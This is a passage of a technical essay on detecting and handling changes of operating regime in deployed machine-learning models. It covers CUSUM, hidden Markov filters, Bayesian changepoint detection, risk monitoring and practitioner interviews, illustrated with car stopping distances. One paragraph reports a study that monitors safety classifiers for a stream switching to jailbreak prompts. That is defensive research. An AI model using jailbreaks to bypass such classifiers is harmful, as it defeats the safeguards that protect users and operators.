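The reservoir helped all three base methods. But restoring the original model at fixed intervals, which discards everything learned about earlier conditions, did about as well with EATA and ROID and better with ETA. Much of the reservoir's benefit on this test may therefore come from limiting how much errors accumulate, which doesn't require dividing the data into regimes.

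Lim and colleagues also repeated four of the most difficult kinds of damage 20 times, a test that should favour separate memories. ROID's accuracy alone rose from 35.3% on the first visit to 38.0% on the last. With the reservoir it improved faster, from 31.5% to 37.1%, but didn't catch up. Their own method reached 43.0%. These results conflict with the 3.4-point gain that *ReservoirTTA* reports for ROID on ImageNet-C. Neither result is conclusive, because the two tests used different sets of damage and different versions of ROID, and Lim and colleagues were promoting a competing method. Together they suggest that the advantage of separate parameters over a well-regulated single model is small and depends on the details of the test.

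Storing the results of adaptation for each condition can still save time. In *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Cygert and Masana (2026) found that most of the improvement comes soon after a condition begins. Their system stops adapting once its parameters settle, stores the result as a vector of 2,304 numbers, and draws on its stored vectors when it detects another change. At four bytes per number, each vector takes up about 9 kilobytes, so the limit on the number of regimes is how well the system can tell them apart rather than storage.

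### What unlabelled data cannot supply

All these tests make conditions recur by design, so they measure what a system gains if premise 1 is true. Finding out how often conditions recur in a real deployment requires long records from that deployment. Most existing methods weren't built for recurrence. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) observes that these methods mainly try to preserve what the model knew before deployment, rather than what it has since learned about the conditions it has met.

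The survey also covers only covariate shift. As an example of a shift it excludes, it describes a road surface whose features indicate safety when dry and danger when wet. A camera might show that the road is wet, and clustering images by style might then separate wet from dry scenes quite reliably, but unlabelled images contain no stopping distances. Making a model more confident in its prediction of 29.1 m would not move that prediction towards 51.0 m.

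Unlike most image recognition systems, a car that predicts its stopping distance can measure the right answer a few seconds later. A system that stored these measurements by cluster could estimate the average distance for wet stops from 20 m/s to within about 2 m after ten such stops. It would not need people to label the data, but it would need a cluster that corresponds to wet roads.

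## Detecting that the regime has changed

Measured stopping distances can also show that the road has become wet. Premise 4 requires the router to detect such a change in time. Some deployments have no signal that indicates the regime. Even a good signal is noisy, so a detector needs to collect enough data before it can raise a reliable alarm.

"Detecting a shift" can mean establishing that the distribution has changed, identifying which known regime is now in force, or recognizing that no specialist fits because none has trained on the current regime. A monitor may do only the first, but a router also needs the second. After the diesel spill, a test for change will correctly raise an alarm, but a rule that can only choose between dry and wet will choose wet and predict half the distance the car needs.

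### The cumulative-sum test

The standard test for a change between two known distributions is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. For each new observation x, it computes the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of x after the change, f₁(x), and before it, f₀(x). It adds this number to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

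Zₙ = max(0, Zₙ₋₁ + log(f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)))

The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

If both distributions are Gaussian with standard deviation σ and their means differ by δ, the log-ratio is δ/σ² times the distance of x above the midpoint of the two means. For stops from 20 m/s on dry and wet roads, the log-ratio is 0.61 for every metre beyond 40 m. Suppose four successive stops take 28, 33, 48 and 53 m. The first two contribute −7.3 and −4.3, but the total cannot fall below zero, so it stays there. The third raises it to 4.8 and the fourth to 12.7.

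On average, each stop lowers the total by δ²/(2σ²) on a dry road and raises it by the same amount on a wet one. The floor at zero prevents a long dry spell from building up a large negative total that the first wet stops would have to cancel. The quantity δ²/(2σ²) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much evidence one observation supplies on average. Its unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

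### False alarms and delay

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. While the road stays dry, the likelihood ratio of each stop has an expected value of 1, so the product of the ratios from a given stop onward has a probability of at most e^(−h) of ever reaching e^h. The test in effect starts a new product at every stop, so the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h stops. Flynn and Yoo (2019) prove this bound in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*. Allowing one false alarm in 10,000 stops gives h = ln 10,000, or about 9.2.

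After the change, the total has to climb to h in steps that average δ²/(2σ²), so the delay is roughly

h / (δ²/(2σ²)) = 2σ²h/δ²

The table applies this to several changes, with σ = 6 m and h = 9.2.

| Change | Gap | Evidence per stop (nats) | Delay (stops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry to wet, from 20 m/s | 21.8 m | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| Dry to half-dry, from 20 m/s | 7.9 m | 0.88 | 10.5 |
| Dry to wet, from 10 m/s | 5.5 m | 0.41 | 22 |
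| One dry asphalt to another, from 20 m/s | 1.5 m | 0.031 | 295 |

The delay grows slowly as false alarms become rarer, because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the interval between them. Making false alarms 100 times rarer, from one in 10,000 observations to one in a million, lengthens the delay by half. Halving the gap δ has a much larger effect, quadrupling the delay.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no other test can improve on this ratio of threshold to divergence in the limit of very rare false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains this bound by noting that a detector allowed one false alarm in γ observations has to collect ln γ nats before it stops, and each observation supplies only the divergence. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that CUSUM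 has the smallest worst-case delay for any permitted rate of false alarms, not only very low ones.

The figures in the table are approximations. The table gives a delay of 1.4 stops from dry to wet, but the actual average is about two, including the stop that sets off the alarm. The bound e^h is also conservative. For the two kinds of asphalt, a threshold of 9.2 would produce a false alarm only once in about 430,000 stops. A threshold of about 5.5 would be enough to limit false alarms to one in 10,000 stops, and it would shorten the delay from 295 stops to roughly 150.

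*Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the waiting time for a false alarm is close to exponentially distributed when the threshold is high. If the average wait is 10,000 observations, the chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 is therefore about 10%.

These calculations assume that the noise is Gaussian and independent from one stop to the next, that both distributions are known, and that the car measures each distance immediately. If the measurements arrive 50 stops late, the delay grows by 50 stops. Assuming the wrong distribution can be worse than getting the data late. A test designed to detect a rise of δ in the mean accumulates evidence only if the actual rise exceeds δ/2. On the half-dry road, where the average stop takes 37.1 m, a test designed for a wet road loses 1.8 nats of evidence per stop, so it will usually not raise an alarm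 even though the dry specialist is now off by 8 m. The table's figure of ten or eleven stops applies only to a test designed for the half-dry road.

### Regimes shorter than the delay

If a regime lasts for L observations and detecting it takes D, the right specialist is in use for at most L − D of them. Detecting a wet spell takes about two stops, which is 10% of a spell that lasts 20. If the asphalt changes every 50 stops, a delay of 150 or 295 stops means the car has usually left the surface before the alarm. Lowering the threshold to about 2.2 would cut the average delay to 50 stops, but the alarm would still tend to come at about the time the surface ends, and there would be a false alarm about every 270 stops.

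A specialist for such a regime is of little use, however accurate it is. This restricts premise 4 more than it may seem to, because the two-regime rule for separate training required only more than 32 stops on each kind of asphalt. A system can easily meet that requirement and still not have enough time to choose between the two specialists.

The regimes that take longest to detect are also those where the old predictor does least harm per observation. Using the wrong mean adds δ² to the squared error of each stop, and this lasts for about 2σ²h/δ² stops. Each detected change of regime therefore adds about 2σ²h, or 663 m², whatever the size of δ, and the total added over time depends mostly on how often the regime changes. Equal totals don't mean equal harm where one large error is worse than many small ones, as it is for a car that needs 22 m more than predicted to stop.

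### Comparing windows of data

CUSUM requires the developer to specify the distribution after the change, which they often don't know. A two-sample test needs only data, because it compares a window of recent observations with a reference set. It raises an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test computes the share of observations at or below each value, in both the window and the reference set, and takes the largest difference between the two shares. With unlimited data, this difference is 0.93 for dry and wet stops from 20 m/s. Suppose the car tests each successive window of 16 stops against a large set of dry ones. Limiting false alarms to one in 10,000 stops, or one in 625 windows, requires a threshold of about 0.46. Roughly half the window then has to be wet, so the test needs about eight wet stops, compared with two for CUSUM. For the two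 kinds of asphalt, the largest difference is only 0.10, so the window has to hold more than 200 stops.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on single numbers. For images or text, analysts often use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a function that measures how similar two data points are. The MMD adds the average similarity within the window to the average similarity within the reference set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and, for suitable similarity functions, positive otherwise.

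A small fixed window can miss subtle changes, while a large one dilutes new data with old. Flynn and Yoo avoid this tradeoff by feeding the discrepancy into a cumulative sum (CUSUM). Their method compares each new pair of observations with a pair from the reference set, subtracts a small constant so that the total falls while nothing has changed, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. In one simulated sequence, the variance of the data rose from 1 to 4 at step 200. Ordinary CUSUM, which was given both distributions, raised an alarm at step 212, and the new method, which had only reference data, raised one at step 225. The thresholds weren't matched, so the 13-step difference only roughly indicates how much not knowing the distributions delays detection.

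### Which known regime is in force

When an alarm fires, the router should stop using the current specialist. With only two regimes, it can switch to the other specialist, but with more it has to identify the new regime first.

A hidden Markov model treats the regime as an unobserved state that changes at random with fixed probabilities. To track it, a filter keeps a probability pᵢ for each regime i and repeats three steps. It first predicts the probabilities for the next observation, using the chance P(i→j) of moving from regime i to regime j:

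qⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢ·P(i→j)

It then multiplies each qⱼ by the probability of the new observation under regime j and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. This is the same use of Bayes' rule that gave the responsibilities in a mixture of experts, except that here the prior comes from earlier observations.

Suppose a dry road has a 2% chance of turning wet between two stops, and a wet road has an 8% chance of drying, so that 20% of stops are wet in the long run. After a series of clearly dry stops, the predicted probability of a wet road is about 2%. The next stop takes 48 m, which is about 126 times as probable on a wet road as on a dry one, so the probability of a wet road rises to 72%. The chance that the road dries before the following stop lowers this to 67%. If that stop takes 53 m, the probability exceeds 99.9%.

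The filter responds faster than a CUSUM with a threshold of 9.2. The first wet stop raises the probability of wet above 50% in 77% of cases, but triggers the CUSUM alarm in only 24%. The filter also makes more false switches, about one in 500 dry stops compared with one in 70,000 for CUSUM. A false switch does less harm with the filter, because the next ordinary dry stop usually reverses it. The filter is faster because it assumes that the road changes often. If the true rate of change were one in 10,000, a filter that assumed a 2% rate would switch mostly because of noise.

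Lorden also worked on the case where one of several known distributions has held from the start and the task is to find out which. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) describe his test in *Beyond boundaries*, a review of his work. The test ends as soon as the likelihood of the data under one distribution exceeds that under every other by a set ratio. When errors must be rare, it needs almost the fewest observations possible on average. How many it needs depends on the alternative most similar to the true distribution. If the candidates were a wet surface and two kinds of dry asphalt, a few stops on a dry surface would rule out the wet one, but telling the two asphalts apart would again take hundreds.

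### Regimes never seen before

Both methods choose from a fixed list of conditions. After a stop of 102 m on spilled diesel, the filter assigns a probability of almost 1 to a wet road, even though 102 m is more than eight standard deviations from the average wet stop. This happens because a 102 m stop is far more likely on a wet road than on a dry one.

One remedy is to add an "unknown" state with a very broad distribution, such as one that treats every distance from 0 to 200 m as equally likely. It fits ordinary stops worse than the dry or wet state does, but it fits a stop of 102 m far better than either. ReservoirTTA serves the same purpose by opening a new cluster when a batch is far from all the stored ones. Neither method helps much when a new regime resembles an old one. A single stop of 37 m on a half-dry road looks like a slightly long dry stop, and only a series of such stops shows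 that the regime is new.

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* is designed for changes to unknown conditions. Adams and MacKay (2007) track the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change, and keep a probability for every possible value. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm

1. computes how probable the observation is under each run length, using only the data from that run
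2. multiplies the probability of each run length by the result
3. splits each product, so that a share 1 − H goes to a run that is one observation longer and a share H to a new run of length zero
4. rescales everything to add up to 1.

H is the hazard, the probability that a run ends at any given step. It is constant if changes are equally likely at all times.

Suppose the hazard is 1 in 50 and the algorithm's prior puts the average stopping distance in a new regime at about 40 m, give or take 15 m. After ten dry stops averaging 29 m, a stop of 48 m raises the probability of a change to 38%. The hidden Markov filter reached 72% from the same starting probability because it already had a model of stopping distances on wet roads. After another stop of 53 m, the probability of a recent change exceeds 99%, and the algorithm predicts about 50 m for the next stop. It would respond to the diesel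 spill in the same way, without a specialist for diesel.

Adams and MacKay assume that each run's parameters are independent of those of earlier runs, so nothing learned in one wet spell carries over to the next. Specialists are attractive because they can be reused when conditions return, and this assumption rules that out. A system could combine the two approaches by using the run length to find when the regime changed, then comparing the data since then with each stored regime.

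The original article demonstrates the algorithm on borehole measurements, share prices from 1972 to 1975 and British coal-mining disasters. The detected changes match known events and visible jumps, but the article reports no detection delays or false-alarm rates. The computation per step grows with the number of possible run lengths, which the algorithm can limit by dropping those with negligible probability.

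The right response to a new condition also depends on why it is new. Hodge and colleagues contrast a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside the intended domain of a car built for Europe, with a rare European sign that has too few training images. The Chinese sign is a reason to hand over control or stop, while the European sign is a reason to collect more data. A statistical test for unfamiliar inputs can't distinguish these cases.

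### Harmful and harmless changes

A change in the inputs does not always make predictions worse. If a driver moves from town streets to motorways, the car brakes from much higher speeds, and a test on speed will detect the change within a few stops. But a dry-road specialist that has learned how braking distance grows with speed will be as accurate as before, so switching to another specialist would not help and might reduce accuracy.

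In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that a monitor should track the model's risk, meaning its expected loss, and ignore changes that leave it almost unaffected. They count a shift as harmful only if it raises the risk by more than a tolerance ε that the user sets. Their procedure has three parts:

- Before deployment, compute an upper confidence bound U on the model's risk from held-out data.
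- After each new outcome, compute a lower confidence bound L on its risk in use.
- Raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

The lower bound has to remain valid however often someone checks it, but an ordinary confidence bound is valid only for a single check. When Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated checking ordinary bounds with a nominal error rate of 10% after every new observation, the chance of at least one error soon exceeded 10%. They instead use bounds that hold at all times at once, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, even if the data keep drifting. These bounds require the losses to have a known maximum.

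In one experiment, an image classifier was trained on clean handwritten digits and tested for a 10-point rise in its error rate on several kinds of altered digits. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although people would probably find this alteration the least disturbing. In another experiment, a model gave a set of candidate labels for each photograph, and the loss was the share of sets that lacked the correct label. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently raised this share by more than 5 points.

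Under drift, they monitor the average risk since deployment began, so a long good period can hide a recent bad one. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of its first 1,000 inputs wrong and 25% of later ones. Even without noise, the average error rate takes about 333 more inputs to pass 10%. To detect changes faster, they suggest starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any test does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ. CUSUM uses the same logic, but with known distributions instead of confidence bounds. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds on the same framework and also aims to raise correct alarms sooner.

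Risk monitoring needs outcomes, which the car gets within seconds but many systems get late or not at all. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses estimated errors instead of true ones and raises an alarm when high estimates become significantly more frequent. These estimates must rely on a relation learned earlier, so they are least reliable under concept shift, when that relation may have changed.

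A rise in risk shows that the current specialist no longer fits, but not which one does. If outcomes are available, the router can look for one that does by computing the loss every other specialist would have had on the same inputs. This applies the rule used in error-based clustering to a stream.

### When observations depend on each other

All these guarantees on false alarms rely on assumptions about how observations are related, and successive observations in a real deployment are rarely independent. Stops on one journey, for example, share the same tyres, driver and load. If the measurement errors at neighbouring stops have a correlation of 0.5, and this halves with each further stop, the variance of a long sum is about three times what the test assumes. For the two kinds of asphalt, a threshold of 9.2 would then produce a false alarm roughly every 2,000 stops instead of every 430,000.

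Conformal test martingales make a slightly weaker assumption. The distributions can be unknown, as long as the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Each new observation receives a score, such as the size of the model's error, and its rank among all scores so far gives a p-value p. If the scores are exchangeable, p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The monitor bets against this uniformity, starting with a wealth of 1 and multiplying it at each step by a factor such as 0.5/√p. This factor averages exactly 1 for uniform p-values, so the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 0.05, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20, and two p-values of 0.01 in a row would raise it from 1 to 25.

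Even with fair bets, the monitor's wealth tends to shrink. After 100 ordinary observations, it is typically below one hundred-millionth of its starting value, and the monitor would have to recover that loss before it could detect a change. Practical versions therefore reset the wealth, which gives up part of the guarantee.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such monitors in *The Premise Is the Problem* on systems that forecast the next 96 values of a series and adapt as the true values arrive. A new forecast starts at every step, so two successive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values and their errors are strongly related. In a simulation without any change, the monitor should raise an alarm in at most 3 of 60 runs on average. It raised one in 2 or 3 runs when each forecast had fresh noise, but in 58 or 59 when the targets overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restored the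 guarantee when the scores came from the true model. On five public data sets, the standard monitor raised an alarm in all 180 runs. Some of these alarms may be correct, since the series may contain real changes, but using only every 96th score greatly reduced the number of alarms.

Han and colleagues also found that adaptation can keep the monitor from detecting a change. After a lasting change, the adapting model's errors returned to normal within 96 steps, while those of the original, frozen model stayed high. Similarly, a dry-road specialist that kept learning on a wet road would turn into a wet-road specialist without setting off an alarm, and would then be wrong when the road dried. A router that relies on errors should therefore measure them on frozen copies of the specialists.

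Detection can still help an adapting model. The RDumb method restores the original model at fixed intervals. *RDumb++* builds on it but restores the model when the predictions show signs of drift. On the test with gradually changing image damage, across nine runs of a million images each, this raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points over fixed intervals.

### Detectors on images, prompts and tables

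Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared ready-made detectors in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to two others. Both shifts harmed the smallest network's accuracy, which fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one collection and from 97.5% to 88.2% on the other. Eight tests from two software libraries then compared the network's internal features in windows of 16, 32 or 64 images with those from reference data.

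Larger windows generally gave higher detection rates. The Cramér–von Mises test detected the shift consistently even with windows of 16 images. It adds up the differences between two cumulative distributions instead of taking the largest. A test based on the Hellinger distance did poorly with small windows. The detection rate counts only shifted windows, so a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%. These results therefore don't establish which test offers the best trade-off between detecting shifts and avoiding false alarms.

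Almansour and Tonguz also tried six methods that judge each image separately. Given one ordinary and one shifted image, the methods ranked them correctly 71 to 77% of the time. At a threshold that classifies 95% of one kind correctly, they misjudged 83 to 88% of the other. They are therefore nearly useless for judging one image, but combining scores over a sequence gives stronger evidence. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, the best method's 77% corresponds to a gap of 1.06 standard deviations between the mean scores of ordinary and shifted images, or 0.56 nats of evidence per image. A CUSUM test with a threshold of 9.2 would then need about 16 images to detect the shift, if the images were independent.

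The published computing times for these six methods are mostly under a millisecond per image, but they exclude the time needed to collect a window of images. A drone that takes one picture per second needs 64 seconds to fill the largest window, and for a router that delay matters far more than the computing time.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a window-based monitor on large shifts. The monitor applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to sliding windows of 100 or 200 scores from safety classifiers, which label prompts to a language model as harmful or harmless. Leong set the alarm threshold by running the monitor on 50 streams without a shift and choosing a value that only about 3% of them exceeded.

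In the test with real jailbreak prompts, which are written to bypass a model's safety rules, each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to jailbreaks. The monitor detected the change in 17 of 20 combinations of classifier, window size and random seed, with an average delay of 32.6 prompts. It detected the change in all ten combinations with Llama Guard and in seven of ten with DeBERTa. Because there were so few combinations, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from 64% to 95%.

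The onset was synthetic, with prompts switching from no jailbreaks to only jailbreaks. By the average alarm time, jailbreaks made up about a third of the smaller window or a sixth of the larger one. If only one prompt in ten were a jailbreak, the window might never reach such a share. Leong also notes that the experiment measures detection of a change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy.

Changes that affect only part of the data are harder to detect in an overall average. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues, 2026) divides the inputs with k-means and runs a separate detector on the errors in each cluster. The detector, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent errors that grows while the error rate is stable. It checks every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part, and if the average errors of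 the two parts differ too much, it signals a change and drops the older part.

The delay formula shows why this can help. Suppose the error rate rises by 20 points in a cluster that supplies a tenth of the inputs. The overall rate rises by only 2 points, so a detector on all the data needs about 100 times as many observations to detect the change as the cluster's own detector does. The cluster's detector receives only one input in ten, but it still raises the alarm about ten times sooner. At a given threshold, the limit on false alarms stays the same, because ten detectors that each receive a tenth of the inputs process the same total number of observations as one detector on all the data.

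Cabrera Martin and colleagues compared six strategies on five tabular data sets. Retraining only where a cluster's detector signalled a change took up to 75% less retraining effort than continual retraining on a sliding window, though the sliding window often predicted most accurately. They created the shifts by altering the data cluster by cluster, which favours detectors that each monitor one cluster. If a real change cut across the clusters, as rain affects stops at every speed, each detector would receive only part of the evidence, and a single detector on all the data would detect the change sooner.

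## Why the deployment context is hard to observe

A change detector needs observations that differ between regimes, and some deployments don't supply any. Suppose a car receives only its speed and the images from a camera, and a thin film of water doesn't show in the images at night. The inputs then have the same distribution on wet and dry roads. By Bayes' rule,

p(c | x) = p(x | c)·p(c) / p(x) = p(c)

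since p(x | c) equals p(x) in both contexts. If 20% of stops are wet, the probability of a wet road is 20% before the camera takes a picture and 20% afterwards. A thousand pictures would not change it either, as long as whole sequences of pictures also look alike in both conditions.

If a router receives only the input x, the router and its specialists together form a single function of x. A shared model with enough data and capacity learns the best such function, so such a router cannot outperform it.

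For a stop from 20 m/s, the shared model predicts a distance of 33.5 m, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 10.6 m. A router that always picks the dry-road specialist has an error of 11.5 m, and one that picks the wet-road specialist for a random fifth of stops has an error of 13.7 m. If the road's condition were known, the error would fall to 6 m, which is due to noise.

### What a further signal adds

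A further signal helps to the extent that its readings differ between wet and dry roads. Suppose the car has a thermometer, and the temperature is below 10 °C at 60% of wet stops and 30% of dry ones. A cold reading raises the probability of a wet road from 20% to 33%, and a warm one lowers it to 12.5%. The best prediction is then 36.4 m after a cold reading and 31.9 m after a warm one, and each is still far from both true averages.

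A road authority might instead send the car a report, correct 95% of the time, on whether each road is wet or dry. The best prediction is 47.2 m if the report is "wet" and 29.4 m if it is "dry". The car could also use its last measured stop. The table assumes that this stop was also from 20 m/s and that the road changes between stops as in the hidden Markov example, with a 2% chance of turning wet and an 8% chance of drying.

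| Information besides speed | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Camera at night | 10.6 m |
| Camera and thermometer | 10.4 m |
| Camera and last measured stop | 7.6 m |
| Camera and road-authority report | 7.5 m |
| True state of the road | 6.0 m |

The thermometer is almost useless, although its reading is clearly correlated with the state of the road. The report and the last stop help about equally. The last stop is no help at the start of a journey or after an hour on a motorway without braking. The report depends on someone else's equipment and may not cover minor roads.

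### Unlabelled training data

A similar problem can arise during training, when a developer has mixed data without regime labels. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that one cannot in general tell from such data alone which relations hold everywhere and which hold only in some environments.

The example has two yes-or-no features, a yes-or-no outcome and two equally common environments. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the outcome under two processes that could have produced the data.

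| Process | Feature 1, environments 1 and 2 | Feature 2, environments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75%, 75% | 80%, 90% |
| Second | 80%, 70% | 85%, 85% |

In the first process, feature 1 is a cause of the outcome and its relation to the outcome is stable, while feature 2 is an effect whose relation varies. In the second process, the roles are reversed. When the environments are mixed, feature 1 agrees with the outcome 75% of the time and feature 2 does so 85% of the time under either process. Each combination also has the same frequency under both processes. For example, both features agree with the outcome in 63.75% of cases, and neither does in 3.75%. Even unlimited mixed data would therefore not reveal which feature is safe to rely on, but environment labels would make it possible to check which feature's agreement rate stays constant.

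The general theorem assumes a structural causal model, in which each variable depends on its direct causes and independent noise. Lin and colleagues treat the direct causes of the outcome as the stable, or invariant, features. For any mixed distribution that such a model can produce, they construct another model with the same distribution but different invariant features.

They also tested this on pictures of handwritten digits in two colours. In one version the digit's shape had the stable relation to the label, and in the other its colour did. In the test data, the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

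| Method | Environment labels | Shape stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL infers the environments from the behaviour of a first, biased model. This works when that model relies on the unstable feature, as it did in the first version, and fails badly otherwise. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features for which the same predictor is best in every environment. It worked in both versions because it had the environment labels.

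The mixture of experts separated wet from dry stops using unlabelled distances. This is consistent with the theorem because the mixture's loss assumes that the distances in one regime scatter around a single peak. If some drivers brake hard and others gently, one road surface could produce two peaks, and the records could look the same as those from two surfaces. The mixture would divide the records in either case. Any method that finds regimes in unlabelled data depends on an assumption of this sort, which the data may be unable to confirm.

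### What side information restores

Developers often have some further information about each example, such as its date or location, even if they have no regime labels. Lin and colleagues use such side information, Z, to divide the data. A small network ρ assigns each example to one of K environments, or partly to several, on the basis of Z alone. The method then minimises

R(f, Φ) + λ·Σₖ [Rₖ(f, Φ) − Rₖ(fₖ, Φ)]

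where Φ is the choice of features, f is one predictor for all environments, fₖ is a predictor fitted to environment k, and R and Rₖ are the losses overall and in environment k. The sum measures how much the separate predictors improve on the common one. If the chosen features have a stable relation to the outcome, separate predictors gain nothing. The method searches for the division that makes this sum as large as possible and for the features that keep the total small in spite of it.

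It finds the invariant features under two main conditions:

- Once the invariant features are known, no division based on Z helps to predict the outcome.
- For every unstable feature, some division based on Z shows its relation to the outcome changing.

The proof also requires flexible predictors, features that each add some information, and instability that persists when another feature is added. Under similar assumptions, Lin and colleagues show that the method fails if either condition doesn't hold. Their guarantees cover selecting features and linear combinations of them, but not features learned by a deep network.

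In a simulation where the unstable relation changed halfway through the data, the worst accuracy over four test environments was 85.4% with the time index, 85.5% with true environment labels and 57.3% with ordinary training. Another test used real photographs of celebrities, and the task was to recognise smiling when it was correlated with gender in the training data. With one other annotation as side information, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses, worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, no better than with ordinary training. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation, which received gender itself, reached 75.0%.

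Another task was to classify land cover in Africa from satellite data after training on other continents. Accuracy was 58.3% with ordinary training, 62.5% with climate as side information and 66.1% with location. Lin and colleagues say climate helped less because it is informative about land cover, which violates the first condition. EIIL, which guesses the environments without side information, reached 64.8%, so such a guess can work well when it happens to suit the data.

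The first condition rules out side information that directly causes the outcome. Friction would therefore be unsuitable for this method if the model's other inputs didn't include it. For a router, friction is the ideal signal because it changes the prediction. Lin and colleagues want one predictor that uses only what stays the same across regimes, while specialists use what differs. Their impossibility result limits what a developer can learn about regimes from mixed data, but their conditions on Z don't determine which signals a router needs.

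### Faults that look like a change of regime

A signal that once indicated the regime can stop doing so. In the earlier example, the wipers were on at 90% of wet stops and 10% of dry ones, or 26% of all stops, and the best prediction with the wipers on was 44.3 m. If the wipers are later on at 58% of all stops, the cause could be a rainy season in which 60% of stops are wet. It could also be a software update that turns the wipers on when the windscreen is dirty as well, so that they run at half of all dry stops.

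In the rainy season, the best prediction with the wipers on rises to 49.5 m. After the update, it falls to 35.9 m. The share of stops with the wipers on increases to the same level in both cases, and any test would detect this quickly. But the right corrections go in opposite directions, and a developer who knows only about the wipers cannot choose between them.

Teams that run machine-learning systems describe a similar difficulty. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. In sessions of about an hour, participants mapped their own system onto a poster, then explained how past problems had come to light and how they had found the causes. The researchers sorted the transcripts by the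 kind of information people had used, extending a classification from earlier literature where it didn't fit.

In six of the seven sessions, teams monitored statistics of their model's predictions. Practitioners found it easy to detect a shift, but in five sessions they had trouble telling technical failures from harmless changes. "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down," one practitioner said of the metrics. Another team expected the share of positive predictions to stay at around 5%. If it jumped to 20%, the team would know that something was wrong with either the population or the model, but not which.

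Some teams narrowed down the cause by recording part of the context. In three sessions they used external identifiers, which assign each record to a category such as a country, market segment or device type. In one session they used slices, which are groups defined by the model's own inputs, such as customers aged 18 to 65. A national holiday, for example, should affect sales in one country but not others. By contrast, one team found that predictions had shifted in every subgroup, with more false positives in some and more false negatives in others, and took this as an early sign of an internal fault. The cause was an outage in a system that supplied the team's data.

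Events outside the system were much harder to use because the teams had no systematic record of them. Instead, they asked business analysts whether a marketing campaign or a supply problem might explain a shift. This can work for an occasional investigation, but a router can't use knowledge that nobody has recorded. Researchers have proposed formal methods for this purpose, such as causal graphs and probabilistic models of expected events, but none of the participants had put them into production.

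The teams also reported many internal faults. Data integrity problems were the main kind of failure in six sessions. In one case, a filter had been removing a quarter of the data for months before anyone noticed. A system that adds specialists automatically may treat corrupted data as a new operating condition and train a specialist on the fault.

One practitioner described a retrained model that had adapted to a temporary event in its training data and performed worse when the pattern disappeared. If the team had recorded when the event began and ended, it could have left those data out or kept them for a separate model.

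The study is small and relies on what participants said about their work. Leest and colleagues didn't check dashboards, alert settings or incident reports. A practice mentioned in three sessions may also be used by participants in the other four, so the counts are at best a rough indication of how common each practice is.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Measured stopping distances would resolve the ambiguity about the wipers. After about ten stops with the wipers on, the average would usually be closer to 49.5 m in a rainy season and closer to 35.9 m after the update. Outcomes can therefore make up for missing context, but only if they arrive before the regime ends.

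In four of the seven sessions, Leest and colleagues found teams that tracked business outcomes such as sales or prevented losses. Practitioners in four sessions reported obstacles to doing so. One team had no way to collect customers' feedback in its product. Others received feedback too late to check results promptly. Even outcomes that arrived quickly could be hard to interpret, because the effect of one model was small and many other things changed at the same time.

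Acting on a model's predictions can make it impossible to observe what would have happened otherwise. If a hospital treats patients whom a model identifies as likely to be readmitted, it does not learn how many would have returned without treatment. A fall in readmissions could then mean that the patients have changed or that the treatment works. Similarly, the owner of a recommender system does not learn how users would have responded to items that it didn't show.

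Teams in two sessions dealt with this by deliberately not acting on their predictions for a small share of cases. The outcomes of these cases show what happens without intervention, but they accumulate slowly. If a team withholds action from 1% of cases, a change that shows up after 20 such outcomes takes about 2,000 cases to detect. A hospital can hardly leave high-risk patients untreated to find out which regime it is in, and teams in two other sessions could not use the method because of regulation or the risk of serious losses.

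### Conditions outside the design

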